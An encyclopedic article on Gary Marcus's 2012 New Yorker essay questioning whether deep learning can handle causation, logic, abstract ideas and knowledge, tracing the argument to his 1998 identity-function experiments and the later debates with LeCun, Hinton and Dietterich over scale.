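# Gary Marcus's 2012 New Yorker essay on deep learning

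## The New York Times report and Marcus's reply

"Is 'Deep Learning' a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?" is a short essay by the American psychologist Gary Marcus, which The New Yorker published on its website on 25 November 2012. Deep learning trains neural networks that have several layers between input and output by adjusting the strengths of their connections from examples. On 23 November, The New York Times had posted a report on the technique's recent successes, which it ran on its front page the next day. Marcus accepted the successes but doubted that deep learning alone could handle causes, abstract ideas, logical inference or general knowledge. He and the field's leading researchers have argued over those doubts ever since.

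Marcus came to the subject from the study of children's language. He wrote his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, under the psychologist Steven Pinker, on how people inflect words. In the late 1990s he ran experiments on the simpler neural networks that psychologists then used as models of the mind. In January 2012 the New York radio station WNYC's page *Gary Marcus* listed him as a professor of psychology and director of New York University's Center for Language and Music. His newest book at the time was about learning the guitar at forty. He founded a machine-learning company in 2014.

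### How a deep network learned

A deep network of 2012 consisted of simple units arranged in layers. The input units held the raw data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. The output units stood for the possible answers, and the hidden layers lay in between. Every connection between two units had a weight, a number that set its strength. A unit multiplied each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, added up the products and passed the total through a fixed function:

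output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming signals, the w's are the weights, b is an adjustable offset and σ is a nonlinear function, such as one that turns every negative total into zero. Without σ, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer can.

Training needed examples with the right answers attached, such as images of handwritten digits, each with its label. Suppose that an untrained network receives a picture of a 2 and produces 0.3 on the output unit for "2" and 0.6 on the unit for "7", where the right values are 1 and 0. The Nobel Committee for Physics, in its *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), describes the quantity that training tries to shrink: D, the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the correct ones. A procedure called back-propagation starts from the error at the output and works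 back through the hidden layers, calculating for each weight how much D would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers D:

w ← w − η · ∂D/∂w

The number η sets the size of the step. The larger a weight's share of the error, the more it changes, and a weight with no share stays the same. After thousands or millions of such corrections, the network tends to give the right label without anyone having written down what a 2 looks like. It often labels new pictures correctly too, if they resemble the old ones.

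David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had shown in 1986 that back-propagation could train networks with a hidden layer to do things that networks without one cannot do. For many years, though, researchers could not train networks with many densely connected layers. According to the Nobel Committee for Physics, that changed in the 2000s, when Hinton and his colleagues at the University of Toronto began to train the layers one at a time on unlabelled data. The layers picked up recurring structures, such as corners in images, and back-propagation then tuned the whole network. Faster computers and larger collections of data accounted for much of the remaining progress. Marcus (2018) reports in *Deep Learning*, a later paper on the technique's limits, that one famous Toronto network from 2012 had 60 million adjustable parameters and was trained on about a million labelled images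 in roughly a thousand categories.

### Markoff's four results

The reporter John Markoff did not mention that network. His article, *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs* (2012), rested mainly on four other results.

Markoff's only example of a machine beating people was a contest in reading German traffic signs. A program from the Swiss AI Lab in Lugano identified 99.46 percent of the signs correctly. The 32 human participants averaged 98.84 percent, and the best of them reached 99.22, so the average person made about twice as many errors as the program. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012), the lab's own paper, also reports that humans made twice as many errors. It gives the size of the test set as 12,569 images, while Markoff wrote of 50,000.

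In October 2012 a group of Hinton's students won a contest run by the drug company Merck to predict how strongly various molecules would act on 15 biological targets. They had entered at the last minute and used no specific knowledge of how the molecules bind. (Markoff first gave the number of molecules as 15; the newspaper corrected this to thousands on 29 November.) *Massively Multitask Networks for Drug Discovery* (Ramsundar, Kearnes and colleagues, 2015) reports that the winning entry blended deep networks with other statistical methods and improved on the baseline by nearly 17 percent in R², a measure of how closely predictions track measurements. It adds that some chemists objected that a good result on 15 targets could be luck, and that the gain was too small to justify the added complexity.

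Google's image system had the most striking hardware and the lowest score. Markoff reported that Jeff Dean of Google and Andrew Ng of Stanford had used 16,000 computers to recognise 20,000 kinds of object, and that the system was right 15.8 percent of the time, 70 percent better than its best predecessor. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011), the paper behind these figures, reports 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total, and 22,000 categories. A random guess would be right less than 0.005 percent of the time, so 15.8 percent is much better than it sounds, but the system still mislabelled about five images in six.

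Most of that system's training used no labels. For three days the network learned to reconstruct frames from 10 million YouTube videos, and one of its units came to respond to faces, distinguishing them from other images with 81.7 percent accuracy. (Always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8 percent.) When Le and colleagues removed images with detectable faces from the training set, the best unit's accuracy dropped to 72.5 percent, about what a simple filter achieves. So the network could learn a category without labels, provided that the training images included examples of it.

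The last result was a live demonstration in Tianjin. Microsoft's research chief, Richard Rashid, lectured in English while a program transcribed his words, translated them into Chinese and spoke the translation in an imitation of his voice. The transcription step used deep learning. In *Microsoft Research shows a promising new breakthrough in speech translation technology*, Rashid wrote that this had cut word errors by over 30 percent, from one word in four or five to one in seven or eight, but he called the result "still far from perfect".

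Markoff's report was partly cautious. He reminded readers that some computer scientists in the 1960s had expected a workable artificial intelligence within ten years, and that a wave of AI companies had collapsed in the 1980s. But he also wrote that the advances held out the promise of machines that converse, drive cars and work in factories, which goes far beyond reading signs. Near the end, Hinton told him that the approach "scales beautifully" and that the networks would improve as they were made bigger and faster. Hinton did not tell Markoff where the improvement would end, or whether it would extend to reasoning as well as recognition.

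### The better ladder

Marcus replied on Sunday, the day after the Times's front-page report. His 2018 article for the magazine Nautilus, *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, gives the date and reprints the core of the essay. The essay first conceded that deep learning was "important work, with immediate practical applications", then argued that it was "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines". The most powerful AI systems of the day, he wrote, combined it with many other techniques, ranging from Bayesian inference, which revises the probability of a hypothesis as evidence comes in, to deductive reasoning.

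In these passages, he therefore asks for additions to deep learning and does not call for abandoning it. The Merck entry only partly fits his description. It was an ensemble, but the methods Ramsundar and colleagues list are all statistical and do not include deduction.

In the essay's best-known line, which he called a paraphrase of an old parable, Marcus wrote that Hinton had built a better ladder, but "a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon". He quoted the line in *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?* (2022) because the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun had just used the same image. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes a similar comparison by the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who said that taking early AI programs for steps towards general intelligence was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing. Stuart's brother,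 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, called this mistake the first-step fallacy. It is the assumption that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, so that any improvement counts as progress along it.

Marcus's ladder comparison does not contradict Hinton's forecast. Hinton predicted that neural networks would keep improving, and Marcus accepted that they might but questioned whether that improvement would lead to intelligence. The comparison is weak because everybody knows why a ladder cannot reach the moon, while in 2012 nobody had a comparable proof about neural networks, as Marcus acknowledged with the word "necessarily". It is persuasive only if there are reasons to think that intelligence needs something more layers and more data will not supply, and Marcus offered four such reasons.

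### The four doubts

Marcus made the four claims in two sentences and worded some more strongly than others. Three describe the techniques as they stood in 2012, and the fourth is a forecast.

Marcus's bluntest criticism was that deep learning techniques "lack ways of representing causal relationships", such as the one between diseases and their symptoms. A network trained on patients' records can learn that fever and influenza go together, and it may use this to diagnose influenza very well. But correlation has no direction, and nothing in the training procedure above identifies which of the two causes the other. This may not matter for diagnosis, since a symptom is good evidence of a disease whichever causes the other. It matters for predicting the effects of an intervention, because curing the influenza ends the fever, but lowering the fever with a pill doesn't cure the influenza.

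Marcus later added an example in which neither thing causes the other. Children's height and vocabulary rise together because children grow up, but making a child taller would not teach it words. By 2018 he had softened his wording, writing that a network could easily learn the correlation but would "less easily represent" where it came from. In 2012 he had not allowed that a network might represent the source of a correlation at all.

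He was more guarded about logic, writing that the techniques had "no obvious ways of performing logical inferences". Logical inference means drawing a conclusion from the form of statements, whatever they are about. In the Nautilus article, Marcus illustrates it with nonsense words. If plonk implies queegle, and queegle is false, then plonk is false, and a reader can see this without having seen either word before. The networks in Markoff's article took in a picture, a sound or a molecule and produced a label or a number, with no step that combined two statements to yield a third. Still, Marcus's wording left open that someone might find a way that was not obvious in 2012.

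Marcus's doubt about knowledge is his least precise. He wrote that deep learning was "still a long way from integrating abstract knowledge", meaning information about what objects are, what they are for and how people typically use them. A system can label photographs of cups correctly without representing that cups hold liquid, or that a cup with a hole in it is useless. His later examples, from his work with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, are questions that hardly anyone has been taught to answer, such as whether a polyester shirt would do as a salad ingredient, or whether pushing a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin.

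The word "integrating" is part of Marcus's point. People already had such knowledge in written form, but he complained in 2018 that there was no straightforward way to put a statement like "all men are mortal" into a network that stores only correlations between features. His claim is hard to dispute as a description of the systems of 2012, but it commits him to very little as a forecast, because "a long way" is unspecific and allows that the goal could in principle be reached.

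These three claims are about the techniques of their day, so strictly speaking no later machine can refute them. Marcus has nevertheless treated the essay as a prediction. In 2018 he cited it when he wrote that deep learning might be approaching a wall, "much as I anticipated earlier". The sentences he has reprinted from the essay do not mention a wall or forecast that progress would stop.

Marcus predicted that deep learning techniques were "likely to face challenges in acquiring abstract ideas", and gave "sibling" and "identical to" as examples. Both are relations, and neither has a characteristic look. A network trained on photographs of brothers and sisters could learn that siblings tend to resemble each other, and would then go wrong on adopted children and on strangers who look alike. Two people are siblings if they have a parent in common, whoever they are. "Identical to" is even more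 abstract, because everything is identical to itself, including things the learner has never come across.

People can learn such an idea from one sentence. Marcus later illustrated this with an invented word, "schmister", defined as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who reads that definition can work out at once whether a friend has a schmister, without seeing a thousand labelled examples. He attributes this to the mind's ability to handle variables, placeholders like the x in algebra that can stand for any person or thing.

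The forecast has two hedges. "Likely" stops short of certainty, and a system that faces challenges may overcome them. But of the doubts Marcus raised, this is the one for which he had his own experimental evidence. In 1997 he had trained networks on the simplest version of "identical to" he could devise, which was to return the number they were given.

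## The argument behind the essay in The Algebraic Mind

Marcus published these experiments in 1998 and built a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), his book about the human mind, around them. Many psychologists of the time hoped that neural networks would explain language and thought without symbol manipulation, which is the use of variables, rules and structured expressions, as in algebra and computer programs. Marcus argued that the networks they favoured could not do this, because those networks fail to learn some rules that people learn easily.

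### Three hypotheses and a target

*Cognitive Architecture*, the book's opening chapter, divides symbol manipulation into three hypotheses about the mind, any of which could be true without the others:

- The mind represents relations between variables. "Add -ed to the verb" applies to any regular verb, including one that somebody invented this morning.
- The mind has recursively structured representations: it builds complex ideas out of simpler ones and keeps track of how they fit together. "The book on the table" and "the table on the book" have the same parts but are different ideas.
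- The mind keeps individuals distinct from kinds, so a person can know something about Felix that isn't true of cats in general.

The identity experiment bears only on the hypothesis about variables.

Marcus's target was the multilayer perceptron, a network of input, hidden and output units in which signals run one way. It was the standard model in psychology in the 1980s and 1990s and, in his view, the only worked-out rival to symbol manipulation. In 1986 Rumelhart and the psychologist James McClelland had presented a simpler network, without hidden units, that learned English past tenses. Marcus quotes their aim of offering an alternative to explicit rules in the book's second chapter, *Multilayer Perceptrons*. Many later models added a hidden layer but were built with the same aim.

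Marcus claimed that symbols fit the evidence about how the mind works and that the existing alternatives did not. He did not claim to prove that the mind uses symbols, and he admitted that he could not rule out an alternative nobody had proposed yet. He also did not argue that neural networks as such were a mistake. The brain is made largely of neurons, so if it manipulates symbols, some arrangement of neurons must do it.

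### Rules that defeat memorisation

To compare people with networks, Marcus needed a task that a learner could not solve by memorizing examples. He chose what he called universally quantified one-to-one mappings. "Universally quantified" means the rule covers every member of a class, such as every whole number or every verb. "One-to-one" means no two inputs share an output. Doubling is one-to-one because only 3 gives 6, but sorting numbers into odd and even is not, because 1 and 3 are both odd. The simplest mapping of this kind is the identity function, f(x) = x.

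*Relations between Variables*, the third chapter, explains that such rules are attractive because every new input requires a new output. A network that classifies photographs can give a new picture of a dog the old label "dog", but a learner of the identity function given 15 for the first time has to produce 15, an answer it has never given before. It can't get that answer from a table of stored answers or from a resemblance to earlier cases.

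### The experiment

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, describes a network with ten input, ten hidden and ten output units. Each input unit stood for one binary digit, so the network could take in any number from 0 to 1,023. When he trained it on all 1,024 numbers, it learned to copy them. This showed that the network could represent the identity function, but left open whether it could learn the function from only some of the numbers.

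In the other condition he trained the network on even numbers only and tested it on odd ones. An even number in binary always ends in 0, so the last digit was 0 in every training example and in every correct answer. The book gives a four-digit version:

| Number | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1010 | 1010 |
| 4 | 0100 | 0100 |
| 14 | 1110 | 1110 |
| 0 | 0000 | 0000 |
| 15 (test) | 1111 | ? |

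Given 1111, people whom Marcus asked answered 1111, but the network generally returned 1110, so that f(15) = 14. Marcus reported in 2018 that after training on numbers such as 2, 4, 8 and 12, his networks also copied some even numbers they had not seen, such as 6 and 14, so they had not simply memorised the training examples. But they failed on all the odd numbers.

Marcus explained the difference with the idea of a training space, the region of possible inputs that the training examples cover. An input lies inside this space if each of its digits appeared in the same position in at least one training example. The number 6 (0110) can therefore lie inside even if the network never trained on it. The number 15 (1111) lies outside because no training example had a 1 in the last place.

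### Why the network answered 14

The failure follows from the way back-propagation changes a weight. For the networks Marcus used, the procedure comes down to

Δw = η·δ·x

Here Δw is the change in the weight, x is the signal entering the connection, δ is the error assigned to the unit at the other end, and η is the step size, as before. For an output unit, δ = (t − y)·y·(1 − y), where t is the correct value and y is the unit's output.

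The last input digit is 0 in every training example, so x = 0 for each connection that leaves the last input unit. The weight change is then η·δ·0 = 0, however large the error, and those connections keep the random weights they started with. When the network is given 1111, the last input unit sends a signal for the first time, through those random weights.

The last output unit learns only to stay off. Suppose it produces 0.6 when the input is 1010. The correct value is 0, so δ = (0 − 0.6)·0.6·0.4 = −0.144. If a hidden unit sends it a signal of 0.8 and η is 0.5, the weight between them changes by 0.5·(−0.144)·0.8, or about −0.058. Further examples lower the output until it is close to 0 for every input. Meanwhile the other three output units learn to copy, but their success does not change the weights leading into the last unit, because its δ contains only its own output and target.

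Marcus called this property training independence, and it explains why a larger network did no better. Extra hidden units give the silent input unit more connections, but training still leaves them all unchanged. Extra layers recode the input in more elaborate ways, but the last output unit still needs a final set of connections, and its target is still always 0. Marcus conceded that the output units influence one another a little, since they all send errors back to the same hidden units. He argued that this was not enough, because each output unit must still learn separately how to use the hidden units' code, however good that code is. He also varied the step size and the order of the examples, with the same result.

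Marcus's networks also failed to generalize when every input unit had been switched on during training. In one test, he first trained a network to invert all 16 four-digit binary numbers, turning every 1 into a 0 and every 0 into a 1. He then trained it to copy the numbers that ended in 0, with an extra input unit to signal which task to perform. The last digit had taken both values during the inversion training, but the network still could not copy 1111. Similarly, a ten-digit network that had learned to copy every number, and then to reverse the digits of even numbers, could not reverse odd ones. A digit has to vary during training on the same function that the network is supposed to extend.

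The same thing happened with words. Marcus took a network designed by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman, which predicts the next word of a sentence and has one unit for each word. He trained it on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", then gave it "a blicket is a". People complete this with "blicket", but the network sometimes produced "rose" or "tulip", and sometimes predicted no word strongly. Marcus argued that training the network on 999 words would not help it with the thousandth.

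In a later blog post, Marcus recalled that most people did not believe the result and that one peer reviewer accused him of a "terrorist attack on connectionism", the name for psychologists' work with neural networks.

### Seven-month-old infants

The argument requires people to succeed where the network fails. Marcus had only informal evidence that they do so with the digits, but he had better evidence from infants. In 1999 he and three colleagues published a study of seven-month-olds, with 16 infants in each of three experiments. Each infant listened for two minutes to three-syllable "sentences" with a fixed pattern. Some heard ABA sentences, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li", and others heard ABB sentences, such as "ga na na".

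The researchers then played sentences made entirely of new syllables. Half followed the pattern the infant had been hearing and half followed the other, for instance "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". A light flashed by the loudspeaker, and the researchers measured how long the infant looked at it. The infants looked longer when the sentence broke their pattern. They also distinguished AAB sentences from ABB ones. Both contain a doubled syllable, so the infants were not just noticing whether a sentence had one.

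To stop infants from learning the pattern sound by sound, the researchers controlled the consonants in the second and third experiments. In one control, the first phase used only voiced syllables, such as "ba", in which the vocal cords vibrate. The test sentences combined voiced and unvoiced syllables, so the first phase offered no direct information about how the two kinds relate. Elman's network failed on this task, whether Marcus gave it whole words or sound features.

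McClelland and his colleague David Plaut replied that the study did not show that infants use rules. They agreed that a network can generalise only if a new item activates some units that earlier items have already trained. But they pointed out that this overlap can arise in the network's internal recoding of the sounds, even if the raw sounds do not overlap. Perhaps the syllables differed in loudness, so that a pattern of syllables was also a pattern of loud and soft. Or perhaps an infant's hearing automatically registers whether each syllable matches the one before. An AAB sentence then becomes "same, different" and an ABB sentence "different, same", whatever the syllables are, and ordinary statistical learning can learn the difference. Infants might also come to treat the new syllables like the old ones during the test.

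Marcus answered that he had made almost the same point about overlap in 1998 and drew the opposite conclusion from it. He argued that people often have to generalise to items without such overlap, so networks that depend on it are the wrong model for much of thought. In *Relations between Variables* he adds that a detector able to compare any two syllables already performs an operation over variables. Elman and Mark Seidenberg had built a network that learned to spot repetitions, but an outside program trained it by applying the rule "if x = y, then output 1, else output 0".

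Marcus had new data against the idea that infants learn during the test. He let a network that learned this way match "wo fe wo" to the earlier "ga ti ga". It then favoured "fe wo wo" over "fe wo fe", apparently because it had learned to predict "wo" at the end. Infants looked longer at "fe wo wo", as they would if they had learned the ABA pattern and found this sentence odd.

That result counts against one model. The disagreement about sameness detectors is partly about terminology, since both sides could accept that infants compare syllables, including ones they have never heard. But a built-in comparison is a single operation, which is much less than a general ability to learn rules with variables. McClelland and Plaut acknowledged that they did not know whether loudness could explain the result.

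### How far the argument reaches

The training data don't make 1111 the right answer, because "copy the first three digits and write 0" fits every example as well as "copy all four digits" does. Marcus accepted that the network's inference was mathematically sound. The experiment shows that such networks generalise differently from people, which is a serious flaw in a model of the human mind. Whether it matters in a machine depends on the machine's purpose.

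People also come to the puzzle with experience that the network lacked. Hadley (2001), in *Very Rapid Induction of General Patterns*, argues that adults complete "a blicket is a" within seconds, too fast for the brain to have retrained its connections, so they must be using skills they already have. Even "blicket" is not entirely new to them, because its sounds and letters are familiar. Hadley nevertheless supports Marcus's general position and proposes what he sees as a better challenge, which is to show that a single network without built-in symbols can pick up such patterns at once, as a side effect of earlier training. Marcus had tried earlier training, but only on one or two small tasks, which is very little compared with a lifetime of language or the training of the large language models that now apply identity rules.

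The result also depends on how the network represents its input. Suppose a single input unit represents the entire number x by its level of activity, and one connection of weight w joins it to a single output unit, so that output = w·x. Training on 2 and 4 pushes w towards 1, and the network then returns 15 for 15. It cannot treat odd numbers differently, because the same weight applies to every number.

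Sharing weights between units has a similar effect. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights to every part of a picture, so if it learns to detect a shape in the top left corner, it can also detect it in the bottom right. A one-digit copier that moved along 1111 would return 1111, because what it had learned from the first three digits would also apply to the last. One critic of a draft of the 1998 paper suggested a design much like this. The Toronto network of 2012 was convolutional, so Marcus's result does not apply unchanged to the deep learning he wrote about in The New Yorker. In 2018 Marcus acknowledged that convolution solves one class of problems similar to his, recognising an object when it moves across an image, but said the solution was not general.

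Marcus replies that both designs build in an operation over variables. The single input unit is a variable, its activity is the variable's value, and a weight of 1 is an instruction to copy. The moving copier runs a small program that copies each digit. This is a fair description, but it narrows his claim a good deal, because it means neural networks can learn the identity function if their design contains something that works like a variable.

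There is also a risk of relabelling every successful network as a symbol manipulator after the fact. Marcus did offer a test, under which two systems differ if they make different predictions or if their intermediate steps do not correspond. The test is easy to apply to a network with one connection but very hard with one as large as the Toronto network.

### From the book to the essay

In 2018 Marcus cited both the book and the essay, and described many of deep learning's weaknesses as extensions of one fundamental problem, generalising beyond the training space. He did not say that the essay's four doubts came from the book, and some match it more closely than others.

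The match is closest for "identical to", which is another name for the identity function. The experiment gives a detailed reason to expect trouble with that function.

Marcus also used the idea of a sibling in his earlier work, to criticize Hinton. In 1986 Hinton described a network that learned about two family trees with 24 people in all. He trained it on 100 of the 104 facts about who was whose mother, uncle and so on, and tested it on the other four. It got all four right in one run and three in another. Marcus objected that the network already had many facts about the people in these tests. Anyone who hears that Dweezil is the sibling of Moon knows that Moon is the sibling of Dweezil, but Hinton's network would need a new, untrained unit for each of them.

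The link to the essay is plausible here, though looser than for "identical to". A person can have several siblings, so the relation is not one-to-one, and Marcus derived the failure from training independence, not from a run of Hinton's network. He made a similar connection in his blog post, where he traced a failure of large language models back to the book. The models could name Tom Cruise's mother but not her son.

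The link to logical inference is again plausible but inferred. The abstract of the 1998 paper opens with a deduction in nonsense words, much like Marcus's later one about plonk and queegle. The rule behind such a deduction holds for all statements, so a system that follows it seems to need placeholders for statements, just as the identity function needs one for numbers. However, Marcus's main experiments tested copying, reversing and predicting words, not deduction.

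Marcus himself connected the book to abstract knowledge in 2018, when he complained about "all men are mortal" and referred readers to the book's discussion of universally quantified mappings. The hypothesis about individuals and kinds seems relevant too, since knowing about objects includes knowing the difference between this cup and cups in general. None of the three hypotheses explains how a system would know what cups are for, which was also part of Marcus's complaint in the essay.

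The link between the book and the essay is weakest for causation. None of the book's three hypotheses is about causes, and when Marcus discussed causation in 2018, he cited the computer scientist Judea Pearl rather than his own book. A system that handled variables perfectly could store the rule "if x has influenza, x has a fever" and apply it to new patients, but it might still have no way to represent that influenza causes fever and not the reverse. Marcus needed a separate argument, about correlation, to doubt that deep learning could represent causes, and the identity experiment does not supply it.

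## How deep learning researchers responded

Little response from the essay's first years is documented. Marcus and LeCun both taught at New York University. An undated NYU notice, *Advances in Deep Learning*, lists a New Yorker piece among recent coverage that featured or cited LeCun. The notice does not give the piece's title, so the piece may not be Marcus's essay. The notice also lists an NPR item, possibly the story featuring both men that the public radio station WRVO (2014) carried that February. If so, the notice appeared more than a year after the essay.

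LeCun gave his general views when he answered questions from the public on Reddit in May 2014. FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA* collects some of his replies. None of them mentions Marcus, but one bears on Marcus's doubt about logic. LeCun named two big challenges for the next several years: combining deep learning with reasoning, and getting unsupervised learning, which uses data without labels, to work. He therefore agreed that reasoning was a gap, but he expected learning to take over more of each task as data grew, as it had in speech and object recognition. He thought this was "bound to happen" for language too. He also advised readers to ask anyone claiming to have solved general intelligence for their error rate on standard image tests.

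Hinton was more hostile to symbols, though he had not always been. In 1990 he edited a journal issue on combining them with neural networks. In a 2015 talk at a Stanford workshop, he compared the idea of reasoning with formal symbols to the aether, the substance physicists once wrongly believed light needed to travel through. Marcus, who also spoke at the workshop, thought Hinton's own proposal resembled a stack, a standard symbolic structure in which the last item stored is the first retrieved. Marcus wrote in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) that he asked Hinton about this at the coffee break and Hinton told him to go away.

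Also in 2015, LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio published a review of deep learning in Nature, in which they called for new paradigms to replace the rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions. The review was not a reply to Marcus, but it conflicted with his view that deep learning and symbol manipulation should be combined.

Marcus and LeCun were still on friendly terms. In *Some things @GaryMarcus might say*, Marcus recalls that LeCun once called him his favourite critic. Before they debated at the university in October 2017, Marcus sent LeCun a list of points he thought they agreed on, and LeCun accepted it.

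### The 2018 paper and the replies

The friendship ended on 2 January 2018, when Marcus posted *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*. In it, he quoted the essay's four doubts, wrote that many of them "remain valid" and expanded them into ten concerns. He gave causation, inference and prior knowledge a section each, and added complaints that were not in the essay, for instance that the networks are opaque, easy to fool and hard to build reliable products with.

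Unlike the essay, the paper also cited other people's tests of recent networks. Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested 16 systems that answered questions about a passage of text, and found that inserting irrelevant sentences cut average accuracy from 75 to 36 percent. One system correctly identified John Elway as a Super Bowl quarterback until they added a sentence about an invented quarterback in a different game. Researchers at the company Vicarious found that a program trained on the video game Breakout failed if they moved the paddle up or down. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found that networks for processing sequences handled small changes but failed badly when they had to combine familiar parts in systematic new ways. These results are good evidence about the networks of 2017 but much weaker evidence about later ones.

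The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main professional association, replied within days. TNW's *That's not how any of this works* reproduces his opening complaint that Marcus barely addressed achievements such as translation and played down others. Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) reports his more interesting objection. Marcus had described deep learning, as people mainly used it, as a statistical technique for classifying patterns, in which a network learns a mapping from inputs to outputs. Dietterich answered that networks also learn representations. A translation network reads a sentence, stores it in an internal code and generates a new sentence from that code. Training shapes this code without anyone designing it, so if translation requires information about who did what to whom, the code will tend to hold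 it.

This is a strong reply to the claim that deep learning "lacks ways" of representing something, because a network may represent a relation even if an engineer cannot point to where it is stored. Dietterich added that deep learning translation systems worked better than anything classical symbolic AI had produced.

Marcus had acknowledged in his paper that networks form their own representations, such as units that respond to horizontal lines. But he thought these representations were "flat", like a list in which every feature has equal standing, so a network had no direct way to distinguish the main clause of a sentence from a clause embedded in it. Lake and Baroni's results gave this view some support. Good translations of ordinary sentences don't show whether a network represents sentence structure, because a system can often produce them without doing so.

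Dietterich also called deep learning a new style of programming, in which engineers assemble networks from reusable parts, such as memory units, and train the whole network. Marcus's view on this point was closer to Dietterich's than the tone of their exchange suggests. In his 2018 Nautilus article, he welcomed memory networks and this style of programming as a step towards symbol manipulation.

LeCun backed Dietterich and suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, which needs labelled examples. This is unfair to the paper, which discusses unsupervised learning separately and notes that deep networks can do it. LeCun's underlying point is stronger. A network that learns to predict the next frame of a video or the next word of a text needs no labels, because the answers are already in the data. Marcus considered the video version and saw "no advance there towards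 open-ended inference". Large language models, which are trained mostly by predicting text, have since become the main evidence against that judgement.

Synced also quotes LeCun as saying that the number of valuable recommendations Marcus had made was "exactly zero". The paper does recommend unsupervised learning of the kind children do, hybrids of networks and symbols, ideas from psychology, and harder tests, but it presents no new system. Its closest example of a working alternative is a program from Vicarious that handled several altered versions of Breakout, and Marcus admits that the program apparently could not learn many different games.

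Marcus answered that science needs critics and that LeCun himself criticised techniques he did not favour. This is a fair defence of his right to find fault, but it leaves open what laboratories should build instead, which was the more pressing question for people choosing a research programme.

The argument resumed that November. Bengio had told Technology Review that he wanted to extend deep learning to reasoning, learning causality and exploring the world, and Marcus took this as support for what he had written in 2012. Bengio had named two of the essay's four gaps, but he had also said that he wanted to build on deep learning, and the passage Marcus quotes does not mention symbols.

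### The objection from scale

In the same exchange, Dietterich argued that deep learning had no known limits. Marcus conceded that this was "technically correct", since nobody had proved any, but pointed to the many observed failures in reasoning and language. It is hard to tell whether those failures were permanent.

The networks that Marcus trained in 1997 had no built-in means of handling variables, and they failed to learn the identity function. But other networks might acquire such a means through training. Suppose a network learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which includes arguments such as "if it had rained, the street would be wet; the street is dry; so it has not …". A small network can guess a few of these endings from common phrases. As the arguments cover more subjects, memorising the endings becomes less practical, and weights that carry out the inference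 would reduce the error on all of them. Back-propagation may therefore find such weights. A large network could then have an ability that a small one lacks, without a programmer having built it in.

In his 2014 answers, LeCun also explained that training is more likely to find good weights in a network much larger than its task requires, because such a network has many equally good sets of weights. He advised enlarging a network until its accuracy stopped rising, then limiting overfitting (fitting accidents of the training examples), and then enlarging it again.

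The identity experiment seems to contradict this, since extra units and layers made no difference. But an advocate of scale can accept that result and blame the training data, in which the last digit never varied. More varied data would enlarge the training space and remove the problem. Marcus himself wrote that with infinite data and computing resources "there might be little need for any other technique".

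The disagreement depends largely on how often people will ask a machine for something outside its training. Marcus expects this to happen constantly, because the range of possible sentences and situations is endless. His opponents can reply that most new situations are made of familiar parts, and that a large enough collection of examples will cover the parts and many of the ways they combine. Arguments from first principles can't decide between these views, so researchers need to test systems whose training data are known.

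In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest neural networks had severe limits, and doubted that more complex ones would do much better. Marcus calls those doubts "unduly pessimistic" in hindsight, and a critic could say the same of his own inference from small networks to large ones. In Marcus's favor, researchers had to change the structure of the simplest networks by adding hidden layers to overcome those limits, because making them larger was not enough.

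By 2020 the advocates of scale had measurements from Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, who found that language networks improved so regularly with more data that they described the trend as a set of "scaling laws". Marcus replied in his 2022 Nautilus article that Kaplan's team had measured the prediction of words, which is not the same as comprehension. He added that the laws were only observed regularities and might stop holding, as the long trend in computer chips arguably had. He also cited tests at DeepMind and elsewhere in which models larger than OpenAI's GPT-3 had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

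The first reply assumes that a system can keep getting better at prediction without understanding more, which the advocates of scale deny. The second is true but doesn't indicate when the trend will end. The third was the most informative, though it concerned the models of 2021 and could go out of date as soon as better ones arrived.

### The wall and the ladder

Marcus's article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" appeared in March 2022. In one of his examples, GPT-3 was given a story in which a thirsty person with a cold accidentally pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink the mixture and die. Another example was a 2021 contest in NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon each time, so players cannot memorise the layout. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by a score of three to one.

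Most of the reaction was to the title, which was less careful than the text. Marcus wrote that deep learning might already be running into limits of scale, "perhaps" approaching diminishing returns. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024), he recalls that hundreds of people on Twitter loved the article and thousands hated it. He suspected that few of those who hated it had read it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ridiculed the article about a month after it appeared, when the company's DALL-E image generator was in the news. LeCun also repeatedly mocked the title.

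In that post Marcus went through the article claim by claim and marked nearly all of them "still true" or still open. He was judging his own claims, and several were too vague to be proven wrong, such as the remark that deep learning is at its best when rough results will do. He also acknowledged "obvious and immense progress", including GPT-4, and said he would slightly soften the title. The title was wrong as a forecast that progress was about to stop. The article's underlying argument, that scale alone would not produce general intelligence, is a separate claim that better pictures could not refute.

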